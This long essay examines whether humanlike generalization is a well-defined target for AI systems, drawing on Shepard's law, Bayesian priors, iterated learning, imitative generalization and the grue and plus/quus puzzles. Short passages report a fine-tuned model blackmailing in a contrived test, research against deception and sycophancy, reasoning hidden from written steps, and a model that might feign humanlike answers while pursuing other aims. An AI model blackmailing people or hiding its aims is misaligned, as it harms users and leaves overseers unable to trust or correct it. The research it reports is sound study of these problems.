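# Whether humanlike generalization is a well-defined target for AI systems

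## What humanlike generalization means and why AI designers want it

Generalization means applying what was learned from past cases to new ones. An AI system generalizes in a humanlike way if it does this as people do, so that it responds to situations outside its training as a human would. Some proposals for safe AI rely on this property because nobody can train a system on every situation it will face, and people are the only kind of agent whose responses to the unexpected are at all well known. It is unclear whether "as a human would" describes anything definite. Human responses to new situations are often unknown, differ between people and cultures, and are sometimes bad.

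Suppose engineers train a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to recognize forks in photographs. The essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* ranks possible tests by how far they are from the training photographs. The nearest test uses the same forks at angles and in lighting left out of training. A new fork of similar design is a little further away, and most evaluations of AI systems are about this far from the training data. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a transparent table against the light, is much further away. Machine-learning researchers call such an input out-of-distribution, or in plainer terms, a novel situation. The essay also puts in this category the hope that a model trained as a chatbot will cope with running the world.

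Whether something is new depends on the learner. The two-tined wooden fork is new to the network but familiar to people who own one, so the engineers can ask them what it is. Running the world would be new to an AI system and to everyone else, so there is no record of how people handle it.

Imitating human behavior is narrower than generalizing as humans do. The engineers could record people's answers to the training photographs and train two networks until both reproduce every answer. One network might rely on the prongs and the other on the gleam of steel. They would then respond differently to the wooden fork, and the engineers could tell which one generalizes as people do only by comparing those responses with human responses to the same fork.

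### The target in symbols

Suppose that a researcher shows a photograph of the wooden object to a hundred adults in one town and gives each of them two seconds to name it. Seventy answer "fork", twenty answer "hairpin" (two-pronged wooden hair forks exist, and look much the same) and ten do not know. The figures are invented, but a general expression for results of this kind is useful:

P(r | s, H, C)

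P(r | s, H, C) is the share of people in the reference group H who give response r to situation s under elicitation conditions C. The bar means "given". The reference group is the people whose responses serve as the standard, and the elicitation conditions are the wording of the question and the time, information and advice people get. In the example, s is the photograph, H is the adults of the town, C is the two-second limit and the wording of the question, and P("fork" | s, H, C) is 0.7. The shares of all the possible responses add up to 1 and together form the response distribution.

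Each part can change the answer on its own, even when the object stays the same. If the researcher asks hairdressers instead of the townspeople, H changes, and "hairpin" will probably be a more common answer. If the same townspeople hold the object and hear that it came from a salon, C changes, and "hairpin" will also be more common.

Q(r | s) is how often an AI system gives response r to situation s. A perfect match means that Q(r | s) = P(r | s, H, C) for every response and every novel situation the designer cares about. A system that met this standard would answer "hairpin" one time in five. Another system might always give the most common human answer, "fork", and its designer could also say that it responds as a human would, although its distribution is very different from the town's. The everyday phrase applies to both systems and does not specify H or C.

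### Why designers want it

Designers have limited control over how training carries over to new cases. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, set out the plans of the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of the company's Claude models. The update reports that alignment training, which is intended to make a model behave as its developers want, "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The problem persisted in December 2026, when models were far more capable than those for which researchers first raised it.

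Training can also spread traits that nobody wanted. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) examined a version of Google's Gemini after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, in this case written by another "teacher" model. This version showed negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. Deleting the training examples that display a trait often fails to remove it. The date confusion and the blackmail were largely transferred from the teacher. For certain small sets of prompts, using a different teacher's answers removed the trait, but dropping the prompts did not. Engels and Nanda could not identify which examples, or which features of them, transferred the behavior. It is hard to imagine a human student learning blackmail from lessons that contain none, and designers hope a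 humanlike learner would spare them such surprises.

Some results are encouraging. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that developed training methods for ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not optimized for, in audits with long conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, public benchmarks already exist for these failures, so somebody had already decided what a good response looks like. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2026), a post on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, compares kinds of training on older Claude models. Training on cases similar to a test of fictional dilemmas raised the score on that test but not on separate audits. Training the model to advise people on ethical dilemmas,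 which resembles the test much less, cut the model's own misbehavior on the test to about zero. What a model learns from training evidently depends on more than how closely the training resembles the test.

One response to all this is to build systems that generalize as people do, and the London start-up Conjecture once made this its whole program. Its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) called for systems "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". The company wanted to reproduce the steps of human thought, rather than simulate neurons, in software that engineers could inspect, and to minimize any computation they did not understand. It expected such systems to be safer for two reasons. When in doubt, they would fall back on human failure modes rather than wholly unpredictable ones. They would also fit the rules that lawmakers and managers had designed with human abilities in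 mind, because they would stay within those abilities. As a test, Conjecture proposed that replacing the people in any arrangement with emulations should not drastically change how the arrangement behaves.

In a footnote to the proposal, Conjecture said it did not expect human cognition to be unusually robust far from familiar conditions. The benefit it claimed was that people know from long experience where human thinking works tolerably well and where its failures cause only acceptable damage. This argument is sensible, but it supports less than the slogan suggests. It applies to situations that are new to the machine but familiar to people, like the wooden fork. When a situation is new to everyone, people have no such experience to rely on, so the argument is no reason to prefer a human response to any other careful one.

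The proposal never got a full public test, because Conjecture withheld most technical details. In *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal*, outside readers asked why the company expected its architectures to be humanlike. A year later the company's head, Leahy (2024), wrote in *Conjecture: 2 Years* that it was "all in" on the idea and had its first business customers. By then the product was a hybrid of language models and ordinary software that would carry out ten simple tasks in order without ever failing or getting distracted, which no human does. The aim had shifted from failing the way humans do towards not failing, which is probably what the customers wanted. In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down and left for ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of superintelligence.

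A designer may not need a match everywhere. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking in a personal capacity, argued in a December 2025 talk that calling an AI system "alien" largely means that it will behave oddly on some out-of-distribution inputs. Image classifiers already do this, though they generalize decently. They can label an altered picture of a gorilla as a school bus when any person would still recognize the gorilla. Carlsmith was answering the argument that alien drives in AI systems lead to catastrophe, and replied that odd behavior on some inputs need not extend to the inputs that matter or be catastrophic. If that is right, Q and P have to be equal only roughly, and only in some situations. Someone still has to specify those situations, and Carlsmith accepts that generalization must be good enough the first time a system could do irreversible harm.

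### Three things a designer may want to match

The hair fork also shows that "humanlike" can refer to different things. A designer may want to match:

- the human response, here "fork" from seventy people in a hundred;
- the human reasoning behind it, such as "it has prongs and a handle, so someone could eat with it";
- the response that humans would approve, which may well be "hairpin" once they have handled the object and learned where it came from.

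A system can give the same response as a person without reasoning the same way. A chess program may choose a grandmaster's move after searching through millions of positions, which no grandmaster could do. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) defined cognitive emulation as AI that follows the same reasoning processes people use to solve tasks, and criticized large language models for working by an entirely different logic. Shared reasoning is appealing because two systems that agree on every known case for different reasons will sooner or later meet a case where they disagree, as the two fork-recognizing networks did. It offers some protection against such disagreements but does not rule them out, since a system that reasons like a person but has read far more may reach another conclusion.

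Reasoning is also the hardest of these to inspect. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so its written steps may leave out much of what produced the answer.

P(r | s, H, C) describes the response directly. It has no term for reasoning, and many different processes could produce the same shares. The notation can represent approval only if C changes so that people answer after more thought and with more information, an idea philosophers discuss as reflective endorsement. A designer who copies the two-second answers also copies the majority's mistake about the hairpin. The designer should want that mistake in a model of how people behave, such as one used to test a road sign, but usually not in a safe assistant.

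### Three senses of "well defined"

Whichever of these the designer picks, the question whether the target is well defined has three parts.

The first question is whether, for a given s, H and C, some set of shares is the true one even if nobody has ever run the trial. For the photograph there surely is one, or nearly so, because the townspeople exist and the trial would take an afternoon. This is much less obvious for a situation that nobody has encountered and nobody can yet describe to the people whose responses are in question.

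The question "What would a human call this?" has one correct answer for the townspeople and another for the hairdressers, and it doesn't specify which group is meant. Disagreement within a group, by contrast, is a problem only for a designer who wants a single human answer. If the townspeople split 70%, 20% and 10% among three names, a designer who wants to reproduce the whole distribution can work with that, because the split is itself one fact about the town.

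The last question is whether anyone can find out the fact. There may well be a single, settled answer to how adults in the same town would have named the object in 1900, but none of them are alive to ask.

These answers can differ for the same target, and each failure calls for a different remedy. If there are several facts, the designer can choose a reference group and a set of conditions, but should defend that choice because it cannot be settled by measurement. If the fact exists but is out of reach, better methods or a near substitute may help. Until then, a system could match people exactly and nobody would be able to tell. If there is no fact, more data about people will not help, and the designer has to decide on some other basis what the system should do.

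## Formal definitions of how people generalize

A formula for human generalization would let a designer calculate P(r | s, H, C) for situations in which nobody has yet observed people. Psychologists have proposed a law based on similarity and a broader theory based on probability. AI researchers have designed a training scheme around the broader theory.

### Shepard's law

In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed a universal law of generalization. Someone who learns that one thing has a property will to some extent expect it in other things too. Shepard proposed that this expectation falls off roughly exponentially with psychological distance, which is how different the two things seem to that person. In symbols,

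g(d) = e^(−bd)

where g(d) is the strength of the expectation at distance d and b is a positive number that sets how quickly it falls. Each further step of the same length removes the same fraction. Suppose a mushroom makes someone ill, and they think a slightly different mushroom has a 50% chance of being poisonous too. They will then give 25% to a mushroom twice as far away and 12.5% to one three times as far away.

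No instrument measures psychological distance directly, and physical differences are an unreliable guide to it. Red and violet light, for example, are at opposite ends of the visible spectrum but look fairly alike. Researchers instead ask people how similar each pair of items is, or count how often people confuse them. In a method called multidimensional scaling, a computer program then places the items as points on a map so that pairs people find similar lie close together. Shepard's version assumes only that similarity decreases with distance, so the exponential shape of the curve is a finding and does not come from the method.

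A map of 100 items takes about 10,000 judgments, and for decades researchers tested the law on small sets of simple items such as colors, speech sounds and Morse code signals. Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023), in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, used photographs of animals, fruits and vegetables, 120 of each. They took 214,200 similarity ratings from an earlier study and collected 390,819 new judgments from 2,406 people in the United States. These people judged how likely the animal in the right image was to have a made-up enzyme if the animal in the left image had it. An exponential curve fitted the similarity ratings clearly better than a straight line did, and the enzyme judgments slightly better. After a correction for noise in the ratings, the exponential curve's predictions correlated with the judgments at 0.96 on average. A quadratic curve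 did almost as well, so the evidence is stronger for a fall that is steep at first and then flattens than for an exactly exponential one.

The study also shows that the distance between items depends on the question people are asked. Their similarity judgments and generalizations correlated at 0.71 for animals, 0.55 for fruits and only 0.36 for vegetables. Some of the disagreement is noise, but Marjieh and colleagues suggest that people may also weigh an item's features differently when they judge similarity than when they generalize. In P(r | s, H, C), the wording of the question is part of C, so changing it can change the distances between items.

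Shepard and Kannappan, in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, explain where the curve comes from. Suppose an animal eats an unfamiliar plant and finds it edible. The plant belongs to a natural kind whose members are all edible, and this kind occupies a region of the map, but the animal does not know the region's size or boundaries. Most of the regions that could contain the first plant also contain a second plant close to it, while few contain a distant one. Adding up all the possible regions gives a nearly exponential curve. The result depends very little on how probable the animal considers regions of different sizes and shapes.

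Shepard's curve hardly depends on the learner's assumptions. He saw this as a strength because he wanted a law that would hold for intelligent beings anywhere in the universe, and he found the same curve in pigeons' responses to colors. But it is a serious limitation for designers of AI systems, because the curve cannot distinguish a human learner from any other. An AI system could follow the law perfectly even if its map placed huskies closer to snowmen than to wolves. Whether a system generalizes like a human depends on the map, and researchers can draw the human map only for items that people have already judged, which excludes situations nobody has encountered.

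### Adding up hypotheses

In 2001 Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths extended Shepard's reasoning to several examples at once and to things that do not fit on a map. Their account is Bayesian. The learner has a set of hypotheses about which things share the property, and a prior, which is how plausible the learner finds each hypothesis before seeing the data. The data turn the prior into a posterior, the plausibility of each hypothesis afterwards. To judge a new case y after seeing examples X, the learner adds up the posterior of every hypothesis that contains y:

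p(y | X) = Σ p(h | X), summed over all h that contain y

The posterior comes from Bayes' rule, in which ∝ means "is proportional to":

p(h | X) ∝ p(X | h) × p(h)

Here p(h) is the prior and p(X | h), the likelihood, is the probability of seeing these examples if h is true. If the examples are n random draws from the |h| members of a hypothesis, the likelihood is 1/|h|ⁿ for any h that contains them all and zero for any other. Among hypotheses that contain every example, smaller ones therefore gain probability relative to larger ones, and the gain grows with each example.

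Tenenbaum studied this with a number game in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*. A computer program accepts some of the numbers from 1 to 100. The player sees one or more accepted numbers, picked at random, and judges which others the program would accept. Suppose only two rules are possible, "even numbers", with 50 members, and "powers of two", with six (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64). If the player sees 16, the likelihood is 1/6 under powers of two and 1/50 under even numbers, a ratio of 8.3 to 1 in favor of powers of two. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, the ratio is 8.3 to the fourth power, or about 4,800 to 1, because four even numbers picked at random are very unlikely to all be powers of two.

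Two players may have different priors. Ana initially finds the rules equally plausible. Ben favors the even-number rule 100 to 1, perhaps because he has played before and the answer was usually something simple. Both have to say whether the program accepts 10, which is even but not a power of two.

| Numbers seen | Evidence for powers of two | Ana's probability for 10 | Ben's probability for 10 |
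|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8.3 to 1 | 11% | 92% |
| 16, 8 | 69 to 1 | 1.4% | 59% |
| 16, 8, 2 | 579 to 1 | 0.2% | 15% |
| 16, 8, 2, 64 | 4,823 to 1 | 0.02% | 2% |

After one number, Ben still favors even numbers by 12 to 1. After four, he favors powers of two by 48 to 1 and practically agrees with Ana. Both saw the same numbers and reasoned correctly, so their disagreement after the first number comes entirely from their priors. Averaging their answers at that point would give about a 52% probability that the program accepts 10, which would make both look undecided even though Ana is fairly sure that it rejects 10 and Ben is fairly sure that it accepts it.

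Tenenbaum had eight people rate the probability that the program would accept each of 30 test numbers. When the only example was 16, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, with 8 a little above 9 and 17 a little above 87. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated powers of two near 1 and everything else near 0. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, which fit no simple rule, the ratings fell below one half for numbers more than two or three away from the examples. A Bayesian model with 5,083 hypotheses accounted for 91% of the variation in the average ratings. The figure fell to 74% when Tenenbaum removed the preference for small hypotheses, and to 47% when the model used only the smallest hypothesis that fit the examples instead of adding up all those that fit.

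These fits are good, but they do not measure anyone's prior independently. Tenenbaum chose the hypotheses himself, guided by people's similarity judgments for the numbers 0 to 9, and left two parameters of the prior free. The results show that people behave roughly as if they had a prior of this kind.

The prior also has to exclude rules that fit the data better than the obvious one. "Powers of two, except 4 and 32" contains only the four numbers the player has seen. Its likelihood is about five times that of "powers of two", and repeats of the same four numbers would increase that ratio. Nobody takes the rule seriously, because it seems absurd before any numbers are shown. The two rules give different answers for 32, which the player has not seen, and only the prior favors including it.

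Priors therefore matter most when data are scarce, and a novel situation is one for which the learner has little or no relevant data, even if it has an enormous amount of data in total. For example, a million photographs of huskies on snow contain no information about how the word "husky" applies on grass. Griffiths, in *Bayesian models as tools for exploring inductive biases*, shows the effect of sample size by fitting curves to noisy points from a quadratic function. With ten points, a learner that allowed very complicated curves produced wildly different ones from sample to sample, while a learner restricted to quadratics stayed close to the true function. With a hundred points, the choice of learner hardly mattered.

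For the same reason, the best way to find a person's prior is to ask a question that comes with very little data. Griffiths describes experiments in which people made predictions from a single fact, such as how long a 60-year-old man would live or how much a film that had taken $40 million so far would earn in total. In cases such as lifespans, their answers matched what Bayes' rule would give someone who knew the real distribution. People's priors can evidently be very accurate, at least for things they encounter often.

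The calculation in the number game also depends on an assumption about how the examples were chosen. If Ana had picked 16, 8, 2 and 64 herself and asked the program about each, they would all be powers of two because of her choices, and she would have no reason to prefer the smaller rule. So two people with the same prior can still generalize differently if they make different assumptions about how the examples were chosen.

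### Measuring priors by iterated learning

People cannot report most of their prior, and their answers mix it with whatever data they have seen. Iterated learning, which resembles the children's game of telephone, is a way to separate the two. One person studies some data and answers questions about further cases, then those answers become the data for the next person, and so on. The influence of the original data fades along the chain, but each new learner's answers again reflect the prior.

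Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such chains end up. Under the right conditions, the probability that a late learner holds a given hypothesis equals the prior probability of that hypothesis, whatever the first learner saw. The core of the argument is short. Suppose the chance that some learner holds hypothesis h is already p(h), the prior. The data x that this learner passes on then occur with probability

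p(x) = Σ p(x | h) p(h), summed over all h

which is how often the next learner would expect to see x. The next learner adopts hypothesis h′ with its posterior probability p(h′ | x). Over all possible data, the chance of h′ is

Σ p(h′ | x) p(x) = p(h′), summed over all x

and this is the prior again. A chain that has reached the prior stays there, and a chain that starts elsewhere moves toward it.

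Griffiths and Kalish work through a case with two languages, A and B. Suppose (the numbers here are invented) that a child of an A speaker learns B 10% of the time, and a child of a B speaker learns A 30% of the time. In the long run A's share is 0.3 / (0.1 + 0.3), or 75%, which for Bayesian learners is also the prior probability of A. If the first speaker uses B, the chance of A is 30% after one learner, 48% after two and 74.5% after ten.

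For a chain of learners to reflect their prior, every learner must have the same prior, know how the data are generated, and update by Bayes' rule. Each must then choose a hypothesis at random in proportion to its posterior probability, so that a hypothesis with a 20% posterior is chosen one time in five. The chain must also be able to move between hypotheses. If learners pass on two or more of them without error forever, the starting point determines which one remains. If learners always choose the most probable hypothesis, the outcome also depends on how much data they pass on, and the chain can exaggerate a mild preference. The link to the prior also weakens if each person learns from several others at once.

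Researchers first tried the method where they already had a good idea of the answer, because earlier work had found that people learn rising straight lines most easily. In one experiment that Griffiths describes, each of 32 "families" was a chain of nine people. Each person learned which height of one bar went with which width of another, and then predicted heights for 50 widths, half of them new. The next person learned from these predictions. Some families began with a rising line, others with a falling line, a U-shaped curve or random pairs. By the end, 28 of the 32 families had settled on a rising line, three on a falling line, and one had not settled.

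Griffiths, Christian and Kalish (2006) estimated people's prior probabilities for different categories in *Revealing Priors on Category Structures Through Iterated Learning*. They used pictures of amoebae whose nuclei were round or square, black or white, and large or small, giving eight kinds. A "species" was any set of four kinds. Participants saw two members of a species and chose one of the fifteen species that could contain both. The computer then drew two members of the chosen species for a later trial, so each chain came from a single participant. Chains with different starting points ended up with much the same mix of species. Species whose members all share one feature, such as a round nucleus, had 69% of the prior probability. A second experiment with three examples per trial gave 65%.

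One result conflicted with earlier research on species in which any two members have exactly one feature in common. Earlier experiments had found these species the hardest to learn, but here each had at least five times the prior probability of any species that follows a one-feature rule with an exception. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the task. Participants in the earlier experiments had to memorize examples, while these participants had all the examples and possible answers on the screen, where the symmetry of such species is easy to see. If so, the prior that the experiment measured depends on how the task was presented.

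Griffiths and colleagues also left out 48 of the 117 participants in the first experiment because a statistical model classed them as answering at random. Many probably were, since most participants were students who took part for course credit. However, the analysis could not distinguish random answers from those of someone who truly found all species equally plausible.

### Imitative generalization

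In 2020 Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed giving an AI system the human prior. *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains his argument that ordinary training uses the "wrong" prior, because the patterns a neural network favors are not the ones people find plausible. Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, illustrated a simplified version of his idea with an example about dogs.

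Suppose a company has a set of dog photographs labeled with the correct breeds and wants to label a second set. Every husky in the first set is on snow, but some in the second are on grass. The company's workers are familiar with dogs but do not know the breeds, and they have no guidebook. A network could learn that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, or that a photograph with many white pixels in its bottom half shows a husky. Both rules work equally well on the first set. People find the rule about white pixels silly, but nothing in the network's design favors the one about the dog.

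The scheme looks for written instructions, z, that people would find plausible and that also account for the labels. It has four steps:

1. People judge how plausible various candidate instructions are, and a model learns to predict their judgments. Most people could not put a probability on a page of text, so in practice they would compare two candidates at a time.
2. People look at a photograph and judge how likely each label is, on the assumption that the instructions are true. A second model learns to predict these judgments.
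3. A computer searches for the instructions z* with the highest total score, which is log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z). The first term is the human prior for z. The second adds up, over all the photographs xᵢ in the first set, the log probability that a person following z would give the correct label yᵢ. As the search moves to new candidates, people judge some of those as well, so that the models do not have to guess about unfamiliar text.
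4. People receive z* and use it to label a random sample of the second set. A final model learns from their answers and labels the rest.

In the fourth step, a worker sees a husky on grass together with the sentence about fluffy, wolf-like dogs, and says "husky". People generalize from snow to grass, while the networks only imitate people on the kind of material they were trained on.

This is Bayes' rule with human judgments in place of formulas, so enough data can outweigh the prior, as in the number game. Suppose people find the description of the dog 1,000 times as plausible as the snow rule. If both fit the photographs equally well, the description remains 1,000 times as plausible. But if workers using the snow rule gave the correct label an average probability of 91%, and workers using the description gave it 90%, about 625 photographs would cancel the preference. A person with the same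 prior who could take in all those photographs ought to change their mind too, so the scheme would be doing what its designers intended. The human prior protects against the snow rule only where the photographs hardly distinguish it from the description.

Barnes wants the system to give the answer that people would give if they had learned from all the data the network has seen. In the notation of P(r | s, H, C), C includes access to z*. She considers it a failure if the system answers as people would today, which may happen when a network trained on questions people can answer goes on giving "human-like" answers even though it has learned enough to give better ones. Hers is the most explicit definition in this section of what an AI system should match, and it describes people in a condition that nobody has ever been in.

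Barnes calls the scheme more of a research proposal than an algorithm and acknowledges its problems. Searching through long texts is hard because a computer can't use small changes to a text to work out which direction improves it, as it can with a network's numerical settings. Much knowledge is also hard to put into words. People learn to recognize a breed more easily from pictures than from descriptions, and it is unclear what instructions would help anyone predict how a protein folds. She suggests that z could instead be a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as "neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". But the notes could be wrong. A part that detects snow would do just as well on the first set if it were labeled "husky detector". People would have to notice that it responds even without any sign of ears or a tail, and rate the candidate as implausible.

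The prior is the hardest part because instructions containing everything a large network knows would fill a library, which nobody could judge as a whole. *Notes on Learning the Prior* follows an analysis by Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, of what happens if people judge the instructions piece by piece. If z consists of 1,000 independent statements and people are 99% sure of each, the chance that all of them are true is only about 1 in 23,000. Real statements depend on each other, so the true probability could be far higher, but people would have to know how the statements are related to estimate it.

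Checking the statements in pairs is not enough. For a roll of a fair four-sided die, the statements "it is 1 or 2", "it is 1 or 3" and "it is 1 or 4" are each true half the time. Any two of them are true together a quarter of the time, and so are all three. Replacing the last one with "it is 2 or 3" leaves the probabilities for single statements and pairs unchanged, but all three can then never be true together. Someone who looked only at pairs could not tell a set of instructions with a reasonable chance of being right from one that contradicts itself.

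Christiano originally hoped that another model could break a huge z down into pieces small enough for people to read. About a year later he wrote that he had moved away from this view, and that z would probably have to reflect the structure of the trained network. Irving came to a similar conclusion. The scheme would then come close to interpretability research, in which people try to read a network's knowledge from its internal workings. It is also unclear what the human prior would be, since people have no opinion about whether a billion numerical settings are plausible.

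*Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes the researcher Rohin Shah, who raised the further worry that the final model, though trained to generalize as people do, may still have other aims and give humanlike answers only as long as they serve those aims. Neither Barnes nor *Notes on Learning the Prior* reports an experiment. In a podcast interview, Barnes said that none of her and her colleagues' ideas "actually seems like it would work."

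### Whose prior, and is it stable?

The map in Shepard's law and the prior in the Bayesian formulas both come from particular people. Marjieh and colleagues drew their maps from Americans who do paid tasks online, and they call for studies in other cultures. The people who learned about bars were psychology students at one university in Louisiana. In imitative generalization, the prior comes from the people the company hires. Workers who grew up with sled dogs might find it plausible that a breed's name depends partly on where the dog works, and workers who have only met dogs in city parks might not. Iterated learning cannot determine whose prior to use, because it assumes that all learners share one. If their priors differ, a chain can settle on a mixture that none of them holds, and in some experiments people do extend the same lessons in different ways.

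A single person's prior may also change. Griffiths stresses that the term covers everything that makes a hypothesis seem plausible, including inborn tendencies, past experience in other areas and the limits of memory. People gain experience over time, and the limits of memory matter less when they can take notes. Some critics doubt that people have a definite prior before someone asks them a question. Even if they do, measuring it can change it. Workers in Barnes's scheme would have to judge a great many candidate instructions, and by the end they might accept rules they would have dismissed at the start. Both sets of judgments would be human, and the formula for z* works equally well with either.

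## Whether there is a fact about how people would respond to a case no one has met

People may not have a definite prior before anyone asks them a question. This is part of a wider doubt about whether P(r | s, H, C) has any value when nobody has met s. For example, a woman in 1950 might have refused meat all her life. All the meat she refused was animal flesh that an animal had died for, so her refusals fit the rules "eat no animal flesh" and "eat nothing that an animal died for" equally well. Only the first rule forbids a steak grown from a few cells in a tank. Nobody in 1950 could have offered her one, and it is unclear whether anything about her settled what she would have done.

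### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s how general this problem is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Nelson Goodman* explains it with a gemologist who has examined many emeralds before some future time t, say the end of 2030, and found them all green. Goodman called a thing "grue" if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald the gemologist has examined is therefore both green and grue. These observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but an emerald first examined in 2031 will be green under the first hypothesis and blue under the second. Anyone can invent endlessly many such words by changing the date or the color.

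"Grue" can be faulted for mentioning a date only because we define it in terms of "green" and "blue". To show this, Goodman introduced a second word, "bleen", for things that are examined before t and blue, or not examined before t and green. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", and could object that our word mentions a date. The two vocabularies are symmetrical, so no rule of grammar or logic can single out the artificial one.

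Goodman's own solution relied on a fact about human habit. People have made a great many predictions with "green" and hardly any with "grue", so "green" is better entrenched, and Goodman chose between hypotheses with the same record by preferring the one with better entrenched words. This describes how people generalize quite well, though it is a rather thin justification for expecting green emeralds. A Bayesian would express the same habit as a prior. But the solution fails where both words have a long history. People in 1950 had used "flesh" and "killing" in countless predictions and rules, so entrenchment gives no reason to prefer either way of extending the woman's refusals. Goodman allowed for such ties and endorsed neither of two conflicting hypotheses when neither overrides the other.

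### Plus and quus

In 1982 Saul Kripke published a reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein that applied the problem about emeralds to people's use of words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. Everyone has some limit of this kind. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A skeptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", which gives the same result as addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If so, she should answer 5 to keep using the word as she always has.

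Kripke agreed that the suggestion is crazy, but all her past sums fit it. The skeptic lets her remember everything she ever did or thought and asks which of these facts makes it true that she meant plus. She may reply that she learned a general method, such as counting out two heaps of stones and then counting them together. The skeptic can then ask what she meant by "count", since she has never counted a heap that large either. The skeptic considers other candidates, including mental images and a special feeling of meaning plus, and concludes that there is no such fact.

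The most natural reply is that she meant plus because she would have said 125 if anyone had asked. Philosophers call such a tendency a disposition. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and a person may likewise be disposed to give a definite answer to a question nobody has asked her. If this reply works, it supplies the kind of fact that P(r | s, H, C) requires. Kripke had three objections to it.

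One objection is that a person's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she is not disposed to give their sum. A function that differs from addition only for those numbers fits all her dispositions as well as addition does. Simon Blackburn replied that a glass also has endless dispositions, including one to break on Alpha Centauri, which it will never reach. Paul Boghossian responded that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri and still be the same glass, but the person might need a brain the size of the universe to add those numbers. With such a brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody thinks this gives her the potential to become world champion.

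People are also disposed to make errors. The encyclopedia's example is Smith, who always forgets to carry and answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. If his dispositions determine what he means by "plus", then 28 is the right answer for him. Jared Warren tried to repair the account in 2020 by counting only dispositions that are stable in normal conditions, when the person is sober and rested. But a person who means plus and adds correctly has the same stable disposition as one who means something else and regularly makes mistakes in calculating it. It is hard to exclude the second person without assuming what she means, which is what the account was supposed to explain.

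Kripke's last objection is that a disposition concerns what someone will say, while a meaning determines what she should say. He wrote that the relation of meaning to future action "is normative, not descriptive". Philosophers still dispute whether meaning is normative, and according to *The Argument from Normativity against Dispositional Analyses of Meaning*, neither Kripke nor his followers spelled the argument out in full.

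### Actual and correct responses

These objections are serious for anyone who wants dispositions to determine the correct response. They lose most of their force against P(r | s, H, C), which concerns only how people would respond, correctly or not. Smith's answer of 28 is a mistake about addition, but it is still a fact about Smith. If one townsperson in fifty forgets to carry, an accurate description of the town has to include the resulting wrong answers. The objection from normativity doesn't apply either, because the share of people who would give a response implies nothing about what anyone ought to say. If chance plays some part in what people do, each person has a probability of giving each response, and the shares become expected shares.

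The objection from finitude still matters, though in fewer cases than it first seems. Suppose a researcher gives people two numbers that each fill a thousand pages and allows them an hour. Most will give up and a few will write down something wrong, so even this case has a response distribution. But there may be no fact about what answer they would give if they could take in both numbers but were otherwise unchanged, because people who could do that would be very different people.

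Imitative generalization aims at the answers people would give after learning from all of a network's data, so it runs into this problem. There is an ordinary fact about those answers if what the network learned can be written as instructions people can read. But if the instructions have to be a billion numerical settings, asking how people would answer is like asking how the woman with the brain the size of the universe would.

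*A Kripkensteinian Dispositionalism* goes further and accepts Kripke's conclusion that no fact makes one use of a word correct. It explains meaning by agreement in people's dispositions or, for a speaker alone, by the stability of that speaker's dispositions. On this view, P(r | s, H, C) would be nearly all there is to know. But a community whose dispositions agree can then never be wrong, so a designer who wants a system to do what people would approve of has to find the standard of approval somewhere else. Arithmetic provides a standard for sums, but nothing comparable settles whether a vegetarian ought to eat the steak from the tank.

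Her past refusals don't settle whether she would have eaten it, but there were other relevant facts about her, including her brain, her habits, the smells that turned her stomach, and the reasons she could have given if asked. If someone had served her such a steak in 1950 and honestly explained what it was, she would have done something. What she would have done is no more mysterious than what an undropped glass would have done if dropped. The question needs a full description of the plate and the explanation, because a disposition is always a disposition to respond to something in particular.

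### Natural properties and natural abstractions

David Lewis answered Kripke's skeptic differently. In 1983 he argued that someone who adds goes on in the same way when the numbers get big, whereas someone who "quadds" starts doing something different, which makes quadding "worse by a disjunction". He thought the world itself makes some properties more natural than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* contrasts being electrically charged with the less natural property of being electrically charged and not part of a fish. On Lewis's view, when two interpretations fit everything a person does, the better one is that she means the more natural property, so she means plus and green.

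Boghossian doubts that one notion of naturalness can cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. Other critics point out that people know what they mean without first working out which properties are natural, and that Lewis's account gives speakers almost no part in deciding what their own words mean. Naturalness is also of limited practical use in new situations. It rules out quus and grue, which were not a practical concern, but does little to settle the cases that divide people. For example, being animal flesh and being the product of a killing are both fairly natural properties, so naturalness gives little reason to choose one over the other.

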